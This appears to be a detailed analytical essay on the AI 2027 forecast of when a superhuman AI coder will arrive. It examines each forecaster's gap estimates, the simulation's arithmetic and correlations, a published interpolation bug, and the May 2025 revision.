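None of the seven gaps is specifically about working with other people or agents. FutureSearch's forecasters raised this under feedback loops, where they expected an AI without clear feedback to have to deal with dozens of stakeholders whose goals are unclear and keep changing. It would need to remember the trade-offs between them and understand what the organisation as a whole was trying to do. An engineer can often clear up a vague request by asking a colleague, but here two colleagues may want different things, and the AI has to know whose view matters more.

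*Comments on AI 2027* argues that benchmarks may never capture some of this work. It uses the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of "legibility", which describes how institutions simplify and standardise things so that outsiders can understand them. Judgements that depend on local context are hard to standardise, so a benchmark would miss them even if its tasks were as messy as METR could make them. If so, forecasters can still include this work in a gap, but will struggle to define a milestone that a test could confirm.

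The published forecast repeats the stakeholder argument word for word as FutureSearch's reasoning for the "other" gap. The repeated text includes a reference to "the previous two milestones", which makes sense for the third gap but not the seventh. This may be an editing mistake, but it is unclear whether FutureSearch counted the same difficulty twice.

Schwarz gave a different reason for the "other" gap. His team thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents, along with deciding what to do first. People would still set the research priorities, but Schwarz pointed out that a single assignment leaves the agents many decisions. Agents told to "Optimize this kernel" (a small program that does the heavy calculation) would still have to choose which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results. The cost-and-speed milestone measures how many agents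 a company can run but doesn't require them to cooperate on one project. The parallel-projects milestone requires codebases to work together, but one agent could manage that alone.

Redwood Research's experience gives some support to Schwarz's point about priorities. The author gave AI a difficult AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. He tentatively estimated that it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and deciding how long to spend on each. Results on this task were easy to check, so a lack of feedback can't explain these weaknesses. The AI also set poor priorities fairly often on the two large software projects, but there it could keep working until the mistakes no longer mattered much. This was one person's judgement of a few projects,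 but it suggests that prioritisation deserved to be treated as a separate gap.

Adoption lag is the time people take to start using a new ability and reorganise their work around it. Lifland and Jurkovic mention it as a slowdown to add after the gaps, but their published estimates include no figure for it. Slow adoption of the superhuman coders themselves would not delay their arrival, because the definition only requires that the company could run them. The lag matters more for earlier AI systems, because the simulation assumes they are already speeding up research, which they can do only if researchers use them.

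## How did the forecasters put a number of months on each gap?

Each forecaster gave every gap a median and an 80% interval, counted in 2024-months. These months include that year's growth in computing power as well as its better algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic published the three sets of estimates side by side:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
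| Engineering complexity | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Feedback loops | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialisation | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Other | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
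| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide to the total, because the simulation adds up draws from the whole distributions.

The forecasters could extrapolate published trends for two of the gaps, "time horizon" and "cost and speed". Their totals for these two are close, at 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch. They had little or no data for the other five gaps, and their totals for those are 18, 11 and 48 months respectively. Nearly all the disagreement in the table is therefore about abilities that nobody had measured well in early 2025.

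For most of their medians, Lifland and Jurkovic chose the two ends of an interval, and the lognormal distribution then fixed the median at the geometric mean of the ends. Lifland's 6.9 months for cost and speed is the square root of 48, the product of the two ends, so the decimal place doesn't indicate precision. Lowering the bottom of an interval to allow for a lucky case also lowers the median, even if the forecaster's view of the typical case hasn't changed. This happened to Jurkovic twice.

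FutureSearch's numbers don't follow the same rule. The endpoints of its interval for feedback loops have a geometric mean of 9.9 months, but its stated median is 18.3. Across the six gaps that the model treats as lognormal, its medians add up to 62 months and the geometric means to 46. Lifland and Jurkovic describe building each distribution from the interval. If the simulation did this, its gaps would total about a quarter less than FutureSearch's published medians. Pooling two people's forecasts may have caused the mismatch.

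### Time horizon

For the time horizon gap, the forecasters used a formula:

gap = number of doublings needed × months per doubling

The number of doublings depends on the horizon AI has at saturation and the horizon it needs. Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of tasks that take a top expert eight hours. METR's horizons were five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so he guessed that going from 60% to 80% would divide the horizon by about 3.5, to roughly 2.5 hours.

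METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a curve where task length drops fivefold between 50% and 80% success, it drops about 3.1-fold between 60% and 80%, which gives 2.6 hours at 80%. This step is sound, but no data support the 60% figure.

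The estimated starting horizon has an interval of 0.5 to 15 hours and a median of 2.7 hours. The horizon AI needs has an interval of 8 to 1,000 hours and a median of 89 hours, a little over half a working month. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes five doublings. Elsewhere, the same forecast uses 4 hours instead of 8 as the lower bound for the needed horizon, which would reduce the gap to four and a half doublings.

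The required success rate of 80% is a compromise. If AI were as well-rounded as a company's engineers, a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough, because METR bases each task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded, and an equally skilled person would often take longer or fail. Current AIs are much more uneven, and one that fails a task usually still fails when given ten times as long, so Lifland thought they might need a rate above 90%. He expected later systems to be more well-rounded and settled on 80%, partly because METR publishes horizons at that level. The model includes no uncertainty about this choice.

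Both forecasters estimated a median of 3 months per doubling, with an interval of 0.5 to 18. The median is shorter than their estimate of the current rate, 4.5 months, because they thought growth might have sped up by the time of saturation. They also lowered it because they thought extending METR's trend to the required horizon would overshoot the milestone. An AI that got that far would probably have learned to cope with poor feedback too, which the model counts as a later gap. They widened the interval because RE-Bench's tasks differ from METR's full mix, and combined all these adjustments by intuition.

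Lifland's central inputs, five doublings of three months each, give 15 months, but his simulated median is 18, and those inputs don't obviously explain the difference. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that it would take 10% more. With his central values, the accelerating case takes about 12 months and the slowing case about 18, so the mixture ought to put the median below 15. Jurkovic's inputs imply slightly more doublings and less chance of acceleration, yet his simulated median is lower, at 16, so the two-month difference between them in the table probably doesn't reflect a real disagreement.

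The intervals are wide largely because the doubling time is uncertain. Five doublings take seven and a half years at 18 months per doubling, but only two and a half months at half a month per doubling.

The estimate that horizons currently double every 4.5 months is based on several trends. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real open-source software.

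There are two reasons to discount the faster trends. SWE-bench Verified's task-length ratings assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, and four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took METR's testers 33 minutes on average. If the ratings are too short for easy tasks, they understate how well the early models did and make the trend look steeper. Kwa and colleagues also thought a trend fitted only to 2024's models was too short to extrapolate reliably.

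Multiplying doublings by a fixed number of months assumes that every doubling is about equally hard, apart from a possible steady speed-up or slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a version of this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how the difficulty of a task for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

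In METR's original data, the 50% horizon rose from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, mostly within the easy stretch. Some of the fast growth in 2024 may therefore reflect easy doublings, and a forecaster who gave it much weight would underestimate the gap. The model's five doublings start at 2.7 hours, well past the easy stretch, and end at 89 hours. The longest task in METR's 2025 suite took people about 30 hours.

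Growth since then has been roughly in line with the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, METR's 80% horizon was growing about 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matches the scenario's dates. Such runs are faster than the model's median. FutureSearch reports that the AI Futures team shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in early 2026. If the doubling time stayed at four months after saturation, the five doublings would take 20 months.

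FutureSearch's median for this gap is 12.7 months, the shortest of the three. Its upper bound is four years, compared with Lifland's twelve. Schwarz noted that OpenAI's o3 might justify an earlier date, but also that the trend could overstate progress because METR's comparison is with merely competent people.

### Cost and speed

Lifland used prices to estimate how long AI would take to meet the superhuman coder's requirement of 30 copies per engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the engineer. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. He cited Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. For trends starting in January 2024, the median was 200-fold.

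He expected the cost of agents to fall faster than this because Epoch's figures leave out the savings from models learning to use fewer tokens for the same task, and because costs should fall fastest when an ability is new and very expensive. On RE-Bench, the cost of a given score fell about tenfold in four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. Later data suggested this drop was unusually large, so he discounted it.

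Lifland calculated that a 30-fold fall in cost would take about 0.35 years if cost fell 10,000-fold a year, and about 1.5 years if it fell tenfold a year. He widened this range to 0.2 to 3 years to allow for differences in speed, then to 0.1 to 4 years, which gives his interval of 1 to 48 months.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note admitting a mistake in this reasoning. Lifland had assumed that the AI would meet both requirements if it finished tasks 30 times faster at the same cost per second, making each task 30 times cheaper. But the company would still need to pay for 30 copies per engineer, and each copy would cost as much per hour as before.

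The corrected calculation counts copies and speed together. It treats a worker who is 30 times as fast as worth 30², or 900, workers at normal speed, because splitting work among many people wastes some of their effort. Thirty such workers are worth 27,000. On the RE-Bench trend, AI gets ten times as fast every four months, which counts as a 100-fold gain, and reaches 27,000 in 0.74 years. On Epoch's trend, a company can run 15 times as many copies at twice the speed every nine months, which counts as a 60-fold gain, and reaching 27,000 takes 1.87 years.

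Squaring the speed is an assumption, but the answer doesn't depend on it much. If a worker 30 times as fast were worth only 30 ordinary workers, the target would be 900, and the same trends would reach it in about 1 and 1.5 years.

The corrected range is therefore 9 to 22 months, compared with Lifland's median of 6.9. Its geometric mean is 14 months, close to FutureSearch's 13.5. FutureSearch's forecasters got there differently. Schwarz explains that they expected token prices to fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold. They worked out several cases:

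- If AI needs only the 30-fold fall in cost and prices fall 50-fold a year, the gap takes 10.5 months.
- If it needs a 900-fold fall and prices fall tenfold a year, the gap takes about three years, which they thought too conservative.
- If AI starts near human cost but is already five times as fast, it needs a 180-fold improvement. At tenfold a year this takes about 27 months, though they put it at 29.

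Jurkovic's median of 6 months is harder to reconcile with his reasoning. His best guess was that the first AI with a superhuman coder's abilities would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would take one to two years at his estimated rate of roughly a tenfold fall in cost each year. He drew that rate from two comparisons. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 on benchmarks about a year and a half later and cost 100 to 200 times less, which he took as roughly tenfold a year but is closer to tenfold every eight or nine months. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did give him about tenfold a year.

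His median is only half the low end of that range because he also thought the first such AI might be cheap from the start. He allowed for this with a lower bound of one month, and the resulting lognormal had a median of 6 months. A lognormal has only one peak, so it can't represent the view that the gap is probably either close to zero or well over a year. Its median here falls between those two possibilities, at a length that someone with that view would consider unlikely.

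This gap may be shorter because agents could already cost less than humans when it begins. The model assumes they start at about human cost, but Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs by METR's agents cost less than a tenth of what a person earning about $144 an hour would have cost. In the simpler model that only extends the time-horizon trend, Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for this advantage by cutting the same adjustment from 6.9 months to 4.

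### Engineering complexity

Lifland treated codebase size as another trend measured in doublings. The milestone involved twice as many changed lines, in files 25 times as large. He thought the number of changed lines mattered more than the size of the files, and guessed that the two increases together were equivalent to making everything four times as large, which is two doublings.

In METR's tasks, code size grows roughly in proportion to task length, so he assumed that the two double at the same rate. Task length doubled about every four months in 2025, and he shortened this to three because growth might speed up. Two doublings would take six months. He halved this to three months because code size should double faster if nothing else about the tasks gets harder, then multiplied and divided by six to get his interval. Jurkovic used the same numbers for the same reasons.

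The computational physicist who criticised the model pointed out that Lifland had already used three months as the doubling time at saturation, when the horizon was only about 2.5 hours. He counted eight further doublings before AI starts on the engineering gap. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.2 months by then.

He is right that the accelerating case is inconsistent, but his count of eight doublings is too high. Eight doublings from 2.5 hours reach 640 hours, or four working months. It takes five to reach the model's central figure of 89 hours and six to reach a full working month. After five doublings, the doubling time would be about 1.8 months, so the next two would take 3.4 months instead of six. Halving this, as Lifland did, gives a gap of 1.7 months instead of 3. This correction of little more than a month applies only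 to the accelerating case, to which Lifland gave a 45% chance. If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's three months is consistent.

A larger uncertainty is whether the doublings of code size continue at all. METR's tasks needed little background knowledge, so they gave little evidence about codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines. Kwa and colleagues separately tested AI on changes to METR's own code and found that models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took the code's maintainers under five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 attempts.

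FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 11 months. They thought the AI would have to handle at least ten times as much code as before, and perhaps understand a million lines to make the necessary changes. They called it aggressive to assume that four months of progress would bring a tenfold increase. Lifland's published reasoning doesn't include that assumption, so they may have been responding to an earlier draft. But his reasoning implies a similar pace, since a fourfold increase in three months is equivalent to a tenfold increase in about five.

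FutureSearch was also concerned about training data. Schwarz explains that if such large changes need new ways of training, the company may need synthetic examples, made for training instead of collected, of good 20,000-line changes to codebases of 500,000 lines. FutureSearch allowed for a significant delay while companies got this to work. Neither side had evidence on whether companies would need such data, and most of the eight-month difference between their estimates depends on that question.

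### Feedback loops

On feedback loops, where the two teams differed most, FutureSearch's median was about 14 months longer than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's. The published summary says that the forecasters estimated this gap from how much worse AI does on RE-Bench without best-of-K scoring. For Lifland, this was the first of three guesses that he multiplied together:

- Removing best-of-K and other feedback during the task would set AI back by 1 to 18 months of progress.
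- That would be 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10.
- AI would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance by learning to do massive coding projects, so he multiplied by 10% to 50%.

He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges. It gave 0.8 to 45 months, and he used that range because it seemed roughly right to him.

Treating the three ranges as independent lognormals gives 0.7 to 27 months with a median of 4.2, which differs from the published result. The cause seems to be a slip in the write-up. If the setback is 5% of the way, the full distance is 20 times as long, not 10. With a multiplier of 2 to 20, the same calculation gives the published figures, 0.8 to 45 months with a median of 6. The model probably used the percentages, and its arithmetic was right.

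The inputs are much less well supported than the arithmetic, since Lifland gave no source for any of the three ranges. He also noted that the ranges should describe a version of RE-Bench with long tasks and a lot of code, not the existing benchmark, but he didn't say whether he had adjusted them.

The discount for skills learned earlier has the largest effect. Without it, the median would be 27 months, longer than FutureSearch's 18. Lifland's ranges imply that AI will typically have covered a little over three-quarters of the distance before it reaches this gap. Changing that share to a third, and keeping his other figures, gives FutureSearch's estimate. Schwarz named the size of the discount as a point of disagreement, along with how much methods like best-of-K would help. Redwood Research's 2026 tests give FutureSearch's view some support, since AI that could do months of easily checked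 work still showed poor judgement on small, vaguer research projects.

Jurkovic used a simpler method. He estimated that best-of-K adds four to eight months of progress to RE-Bench scores and that this captures about a third of the gap, so the whole gap would be 12 to 24 months. He expected the earlier milestones to cover half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. He called the number mostly an intuitive guess.

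He also had data to check it against. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task involved a novel situation, real-time coordination or a resource that could run out. Each additional kind lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length would predict. Jurkovic took the best success rate that AI had reached on the messier tasks and looked up when AI had first beaten it on the cleaner ones:

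| Length of task for a person | Best success rate on messier tasks | When AI beat this rate on cleaner tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | About 60%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | November 2023, GPT-4 | 15 months |
| Over an hour | About 10%, o1, December 2024 | May 2024, GPT-4o | 7 months |

He thought the longer tasks were more representative of the work at this milestone, which favours the seven-month lag.

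Both of his methods therefore suggest a longer gap than his published median of 3 months. As with cost and speed, much of the difference comes from a low lower bound. He thought training on tasks with clear feedback might generalise well to other tasks, so he lowered the bottom of the interval to half a month, which lowered the median. An interval of 3 to 18 months would have had a median of 7.3 months. Halving the seven-month lag for skills learned earlier would give 3.5 months, close to his median, but he doesn't describe doing this.

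The lag is the best evidence any forecaster had for this gap, but it compares clean tasks with moderately messy ones, and working from a vague description of a month-long project is probably messier than either. The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The figure for longer tasks also comes from a success rate of about 10%, far below the 80% that the milestone requires.

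It might also overstate the gap. METR's researchers chose the kinds of messiness partly because they expected AI to struggle with them, so the ratings could exaggerate the difficulty for later models. They found that success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on messier and cleaner tasks alike. Treating messiness as a delay of a fixed number of months makes sense if AI improves at the same rate on both, but it wouldn't if progress on messy tasks had stalled.

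FutureSearch's forecasters gave no calculation for their estimate of 18.3 months. They said that AI would probably have learned to plan well by this point, but that planning could be the main bottleneck if it hadn't. They thought progress was more plausible in coding for AI research than in general planning, where they doubted AI would reach human level soon without feedback that is easy to get.

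Schwarz added that AI systems learn from human raters, from models that imitate them, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. For a software task that takes a person six months, he found it hard to imagine developing a capable AI in much less than six months, because researchers would need about that long to produce examples or verify results.

This argument better supports a minimum length for the gap than an estimate of 18 months. A company could have many teams produce and check examples at the same time, so the first round might take six months regardless of how many examples it needed. The gap would reach 18 months if companies had to go through about three rounds, each building on the last. That is possible, and Schwarz and colleagues argue that AI research depends on experiments that take weeks or months to give results, but the need for three rounds is an additional assumption.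 AI that speeds up the production or checking of examples would also shorten each round.

### Parallel projects, specialisation and other gaps

The forecasters had almost nothing to measure for the last three gaps. They gave reasons for expecting parallel projects and specialisation to take little time, but those reasons don't lead to particular numbers. Lifland estimated 1.7 months for specialisation because it felt a little harder than parallel projects, and Jurkovic gave no reason for his 1.2 months on parallel projects. FutureSearch's medians were only slightly longer, so these two gaps account for little of the disagreement.

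The "other" gap matters more. The only published reasoning for Lifland's 5.5 months and Jurkovic's 3 is the summary's remark that they cover "unknown unknowns". Data about a specific ability can't support such an allowance, but the forecasters could have based it on how far earlier forecasts of the same type had fallen short, and neither made that comparison. Lifland's allowance is 15% of the sum of his other medians, Jurkovic's is 10% and FutureSearch's is 25%.

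FutureSearch repeated its rationale for feedback loops for this gap, so a single passage supports 33 of its 75 months. If the forecasters had the same difficulty in mind both times, their total is up to 15 months too long. Schwarz separately described trouble with communication between agents, which would justify a gap of its own, but he didn't explain why it should take more than a year to close.

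A year later, FutureSearch moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. Schwarz still thought the research bottlenecks were real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development as much as he had expected. He did not revise the estimates for individual gaps, so FutureSearch's breakdown of the 75 months is still the only one it has published.

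## How do the gaps add up to a date, and how uncertain is it?

Each of the simulation's thousands of runs uses one value for every uncertain quantity and so produces a single arrival date. Half of these dates fall on or before the published median.

### One run of the simulation

Each run first draws a date for saturation, then a size for every gap. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that if one ability proved hard to acquire, the others probably would too, so they linked the draws. The program draws numbers from bell curves with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair. It converts each number to a percentile and uses the gap size at that percentile of the forecaster's distribution. If a run with Lifland's estimates draws 18 months for large codebases, his 90th percentile, the typical draw for feedback loops in that run is about 25 months, although his median for that gap is 6.

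In the simplest run, every draw equals Lifland's April 2025 median. AI saturates RE-Bench around the start of 2027, and the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. If that pace held, the superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2030.

The program then adds the field's progress day by day until the total reaches 42.5 months. The pace of progress is the average of two speeds, one for algorithms and one for computing power, because the forecasters assumed that each accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. Algorithmic progress starts about 17% faster than in 2024, which is the middle of the forecasters' range for the speedup at saturation. By the end of the run it rises to 8.5 times the 2024 speed, which is Lifland's median for the speedup from a superhuman coder.

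Two slowdowns work against this. From 2029, computing power grows half as fast, because Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that companies could keep raising their spending on training if they had not yet built a superhuman coder. From about 2028, the number of human researchers also grows more slowly, and the program halves the human contribution to algorithmic progress.

How much that slows progress depends on how AI and people work together. If AI multiplies what people do, halving their contribution halves the speed. If AI's work adds to theirs, halving their contribution removes only half of the 2024 speed. The program takes the geometric mean of the two results, so 3 times the 2024 speed, which would fall to 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, becomes about 1.9.

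The published formula gives these figures for the median run:

| Period | Algorithmic speed (2024 = 1) | Gap crossed, in 2024-months |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2 rising to 2.5 | 16 |
| 2028 | 1.6 rising to 4.7 | 22 |
| January to mid-February 2029 | 4.7 rising to 5.8 | 4.5 |

The forecast uses data from public models, so the last step subtracts the lead that companies' internal systems have over them. The forecasters put this lead at between a week and six months, with a median of a little over one month. A single run at the medians therefore ends in early January 2029, very close to the published median of December 2028 for Lifland's April model.

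The close match is partly luck, because the benchmarks-and-gaps model adds up skewed quantities, and their total is usually larger than the sum of their medians. Lifland and his colleagues also found that a run at the medians gave about the same date as the full simulation in the simpler model, which only extends the time-horizon trend.

### Why the total is longer than the medians suggest

Suppose there are two gaps, and each is equally likely to take one, three or nine months. Each has a median of three months, so the medians add up to six. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months. The median total is 10 months, not six, because five of the nine combinations include a nine-month gap, and those all total at least 10 months.

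Suppose the two gaps always match, so that a nine-month draw for one means a nine-month draw for the other. The total can then only be 2, 6 or 18 months, and the median is back to 6. The chances of the extremes, 2 and 18 months, each rise from one in nine to one in three. The average stays at 8.7 months, since correlation doesn't change the average of a sum.

Lifland's estimates are much more skewed than this. His distribution for cost and speed has a median of 6.9 months, but its average is about 22 months and its most likely value is under one month. For the six gaps he estimated directly, which exclude the time horizon, the medians add up to about 24.5 months and the averages to about 68. More than 40 of those 68 months come from two gaps, feedback loops and cost-and-speed, because they have the widest intervals.

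Here is roughly how the total of the six gaps would behave at different correlations:

| Correlation between gaps | Median total | Chance of less than a year | Chance of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 40 months | About 4% | About 13% |
| 0.7, as in the model | About 30 months | About 22% | About 14% |
| 1 | 24.5 months | About 30% | About 13% |

The correlation matters most for the early dates. Without it, AI would almost never cross all six gaps within a year, because all six draws would have to be short by coincidence. With it, this happens in more than a fifth of runs. It makes little difference to the chance of a ten-year total, since a single very long gap can produce one, but it roughly doubles the chance of a total of several decades.

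Lifland and Jurkovic gave a reason for a positive correlation but not for the figure of 0.7. One argument for a lower figure is that each gap is the time still left after AI has crossed the earlier ones. If AI takes ten years to learn to work from vague goals, it will probably pick up specialised knowledge in the meantime, so a long gap should make the later gaps shorter. On this view, the model gives too much probability to runs where every gap is long, and probably also to runs where every gap is short.

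Skewed gaps and slowdowns both lengthen the forecast's right tail. With Lifland's median speed-ups, 100 months of gap take about 51 calendar months if AI crosses them before either slowdown starts, and about 87 if it crosses them after both have started. A run with a late saturation date or large gaps is therefore delayed by both the extra progress it needs and the slower pace.

The doubling time of the time horizon adds to the spread, but the accelerating case, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, limits how much. If the first doubling takes three months, even an infinite number of them takes only 30 months, because the times form a shrinking series:

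3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 / 0.1 = 30

The computational physicist who criticised the model, who writes as titotal, objected that the date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the current time horizon, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would get there just as soon. In December 2025, Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable way to use the curve, but it means that a forecaster can't change one of these inputs without reconsidering the other.

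### How much AI speeds up its own development

In the median run, AI's help with research shortens the time needed to cross the gaps from 42.5 months to about 25, despite the slowdowns. How much time this saves depends on how quickly the speed-up grows between saturation and the superhuman coder. Nobody had data on that growth, so the forecasters estimated the speed-up at both points and interpolated between them.

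Call the starting progress multiplier m₀, the final one m₁, and the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed f. The published code used:

multiplier = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^f

With a start of 1.1 and an end of 8.5, the multiplier halfway through is 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5, or 3.06. This was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up itself, which is the multiplier minus one:

multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^f

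Halfway through, the intended formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 75^0.5, or 1.87. It reflects Lifland's intuition that going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% one is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The published formula starts and ends at the same values but rises much sooner. Halfway through, before any slowdown, it puts overall AI progress at 2.03 times the 2024 pace, compared with 1.43 times for the intended formula.

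Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in a note added to their forecast that the bug had made the median about nine months too early. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives the same figure for the simpler time-horizon model, so the shift in the benchmarks-and-gaps model may be somewhat different. In the median run described above, the intended formula moves arrival from early January to late July 2029, a delay of six to seven months.

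The critic had found a symptom of the bug by running the formula backwards. The simulation measures progress in 2024-months, a unit that works as well before 2025 as after it, so the formula should also describe the past. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Further back, the multiplier fell below 1, even though 1 already represents progress with no AI help.

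Lifland and his colleagues agreed this was wrong and traced it mostly to the bug. The intended formula can never fall below 1. To test it, they collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research, and found the formula matched them to within the uncertainty of the estimates. They admitted they hadn't run this test before publishing and would have noticed the bug if they had.

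The test is weaker than it sounds because it compares the formula with the opinions of people close to the forecast. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three researchers working with the AI Futures Project. The test shows that the corrected formula is consistent with their beliefs, which the published one wasn't. It provides little evidence about the part of the curve that matters most for the date, where the multiplier rises from about 1.2 to 8.5.

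They also found a smaller error in the simpler model. It started with a multiplier of 1.1 relative to 2024, but they estimated that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by 3% to 8% during 2024, so the additional speedup since then was less than 10%.

The critic reran Lifland's April model with the speed-ups switched off to see how much they matter. The median moved about four years later, but the peak of the distribution stayed in the same place. Another reader who tried this reported a median of March 2031, a delay of a little over two years. In the median run, switching off the speed-ups delays arrival by about three and a half years, to mid-2032, which is closer to the critic's figure.

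Either way, the speed-ups shorten the forecast by years, which is more than most of the individual gaps add. Removing them causes such a long delay because the slowdowns then have more time to act. When the growth of computing power halves in 2029, the median run with the speed-ups is almost over, but without them AI still has half of the gap to cross, and each month of progress at the earlier rate takes two months.

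The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before it has automated coding. This is a large part of why the group's next model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model did.

### The dates and the May revision

The forecasters published dates from both of their models, together with their all-things-considered dates. Each cell gives the median, then the 80% interval:

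| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | None | None |
| Time-horizon trend, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Time-horizon trend, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | None | None |
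| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's date was later when he listed the gaps than when he extended the trend, by 16 months in April and 13 in May. The gaps forecast also has a much longer tail, because it adds six separately estimated gaps, while the simpler model has only one skewed adjustment, for cost and speed.

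The May revision was Lifland's alone. He credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. For each one, he reported how far it moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Model diminishing returns to software research | 8 months later |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
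| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 2 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings get easier | 1 month later |
| Make accelerating growth more likely at longer time horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Raise software's starting share of progress from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier |

The changes add up to 13 months, while the median moved by 15. Lifland tested each change with 5,000 runs and warned that the effects weren't precise to within a month or two, so the smallest effects could be noise.

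The change with the largest effect was in how much AI's help speeds up progress. In April, a multiplier of 3 meant that algorithmic progress went three times as fast for as long as the multiplier lasted. In May, Lifland modelled research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, and assumed that each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same amount of progress. Extra help still speeds up progress, but each doubling takes as much new effort as all the effort before it, so the benefit fades unless the help keeps growing.

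The May revision didn't fix the interpolation bug, which was still in the code when the authors reran the models in December. In the simpler model, the fix moved Lifland's median from February to November 2029. If it moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median by the same nine months, that median would go from March to December 2030, two years later than the date published in April.

The most likely year changed much less. The April version of Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model peaked in 2027, and the May version made 2027 and 2028 about equally likely. The peak of this skewed distribution depends on the runs where several gaps turn out short, and the May changes mostly affected the longer runs. A reply to *Comments on AI 2027* defended the scenario's title against the complaint that its authors didn't believe in their own date. It said that every forecaster's most likely year was roughly 2027,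 even though their medians were later.

Both statements can be true of the same forecast, but they give readers very different impressions. In a distribution this skewed, the most likely year can have a fairly low probability. Someone who remembers only "2027" will think the forecasters expected a superhuman coder earlier than they did.

### From the model's date to the forecaster's

The forecasters moved from the simulation's dates to their all-things-considered ones by judgement and published no calculation. Lifland chose a later median because he thought the factors the model left out were, taken together, more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to bring it forward. But he and his colleagues also mentioned that many researchers at AI companies expected AGI by about 2027, which they counted as support for early dates from outside the model.

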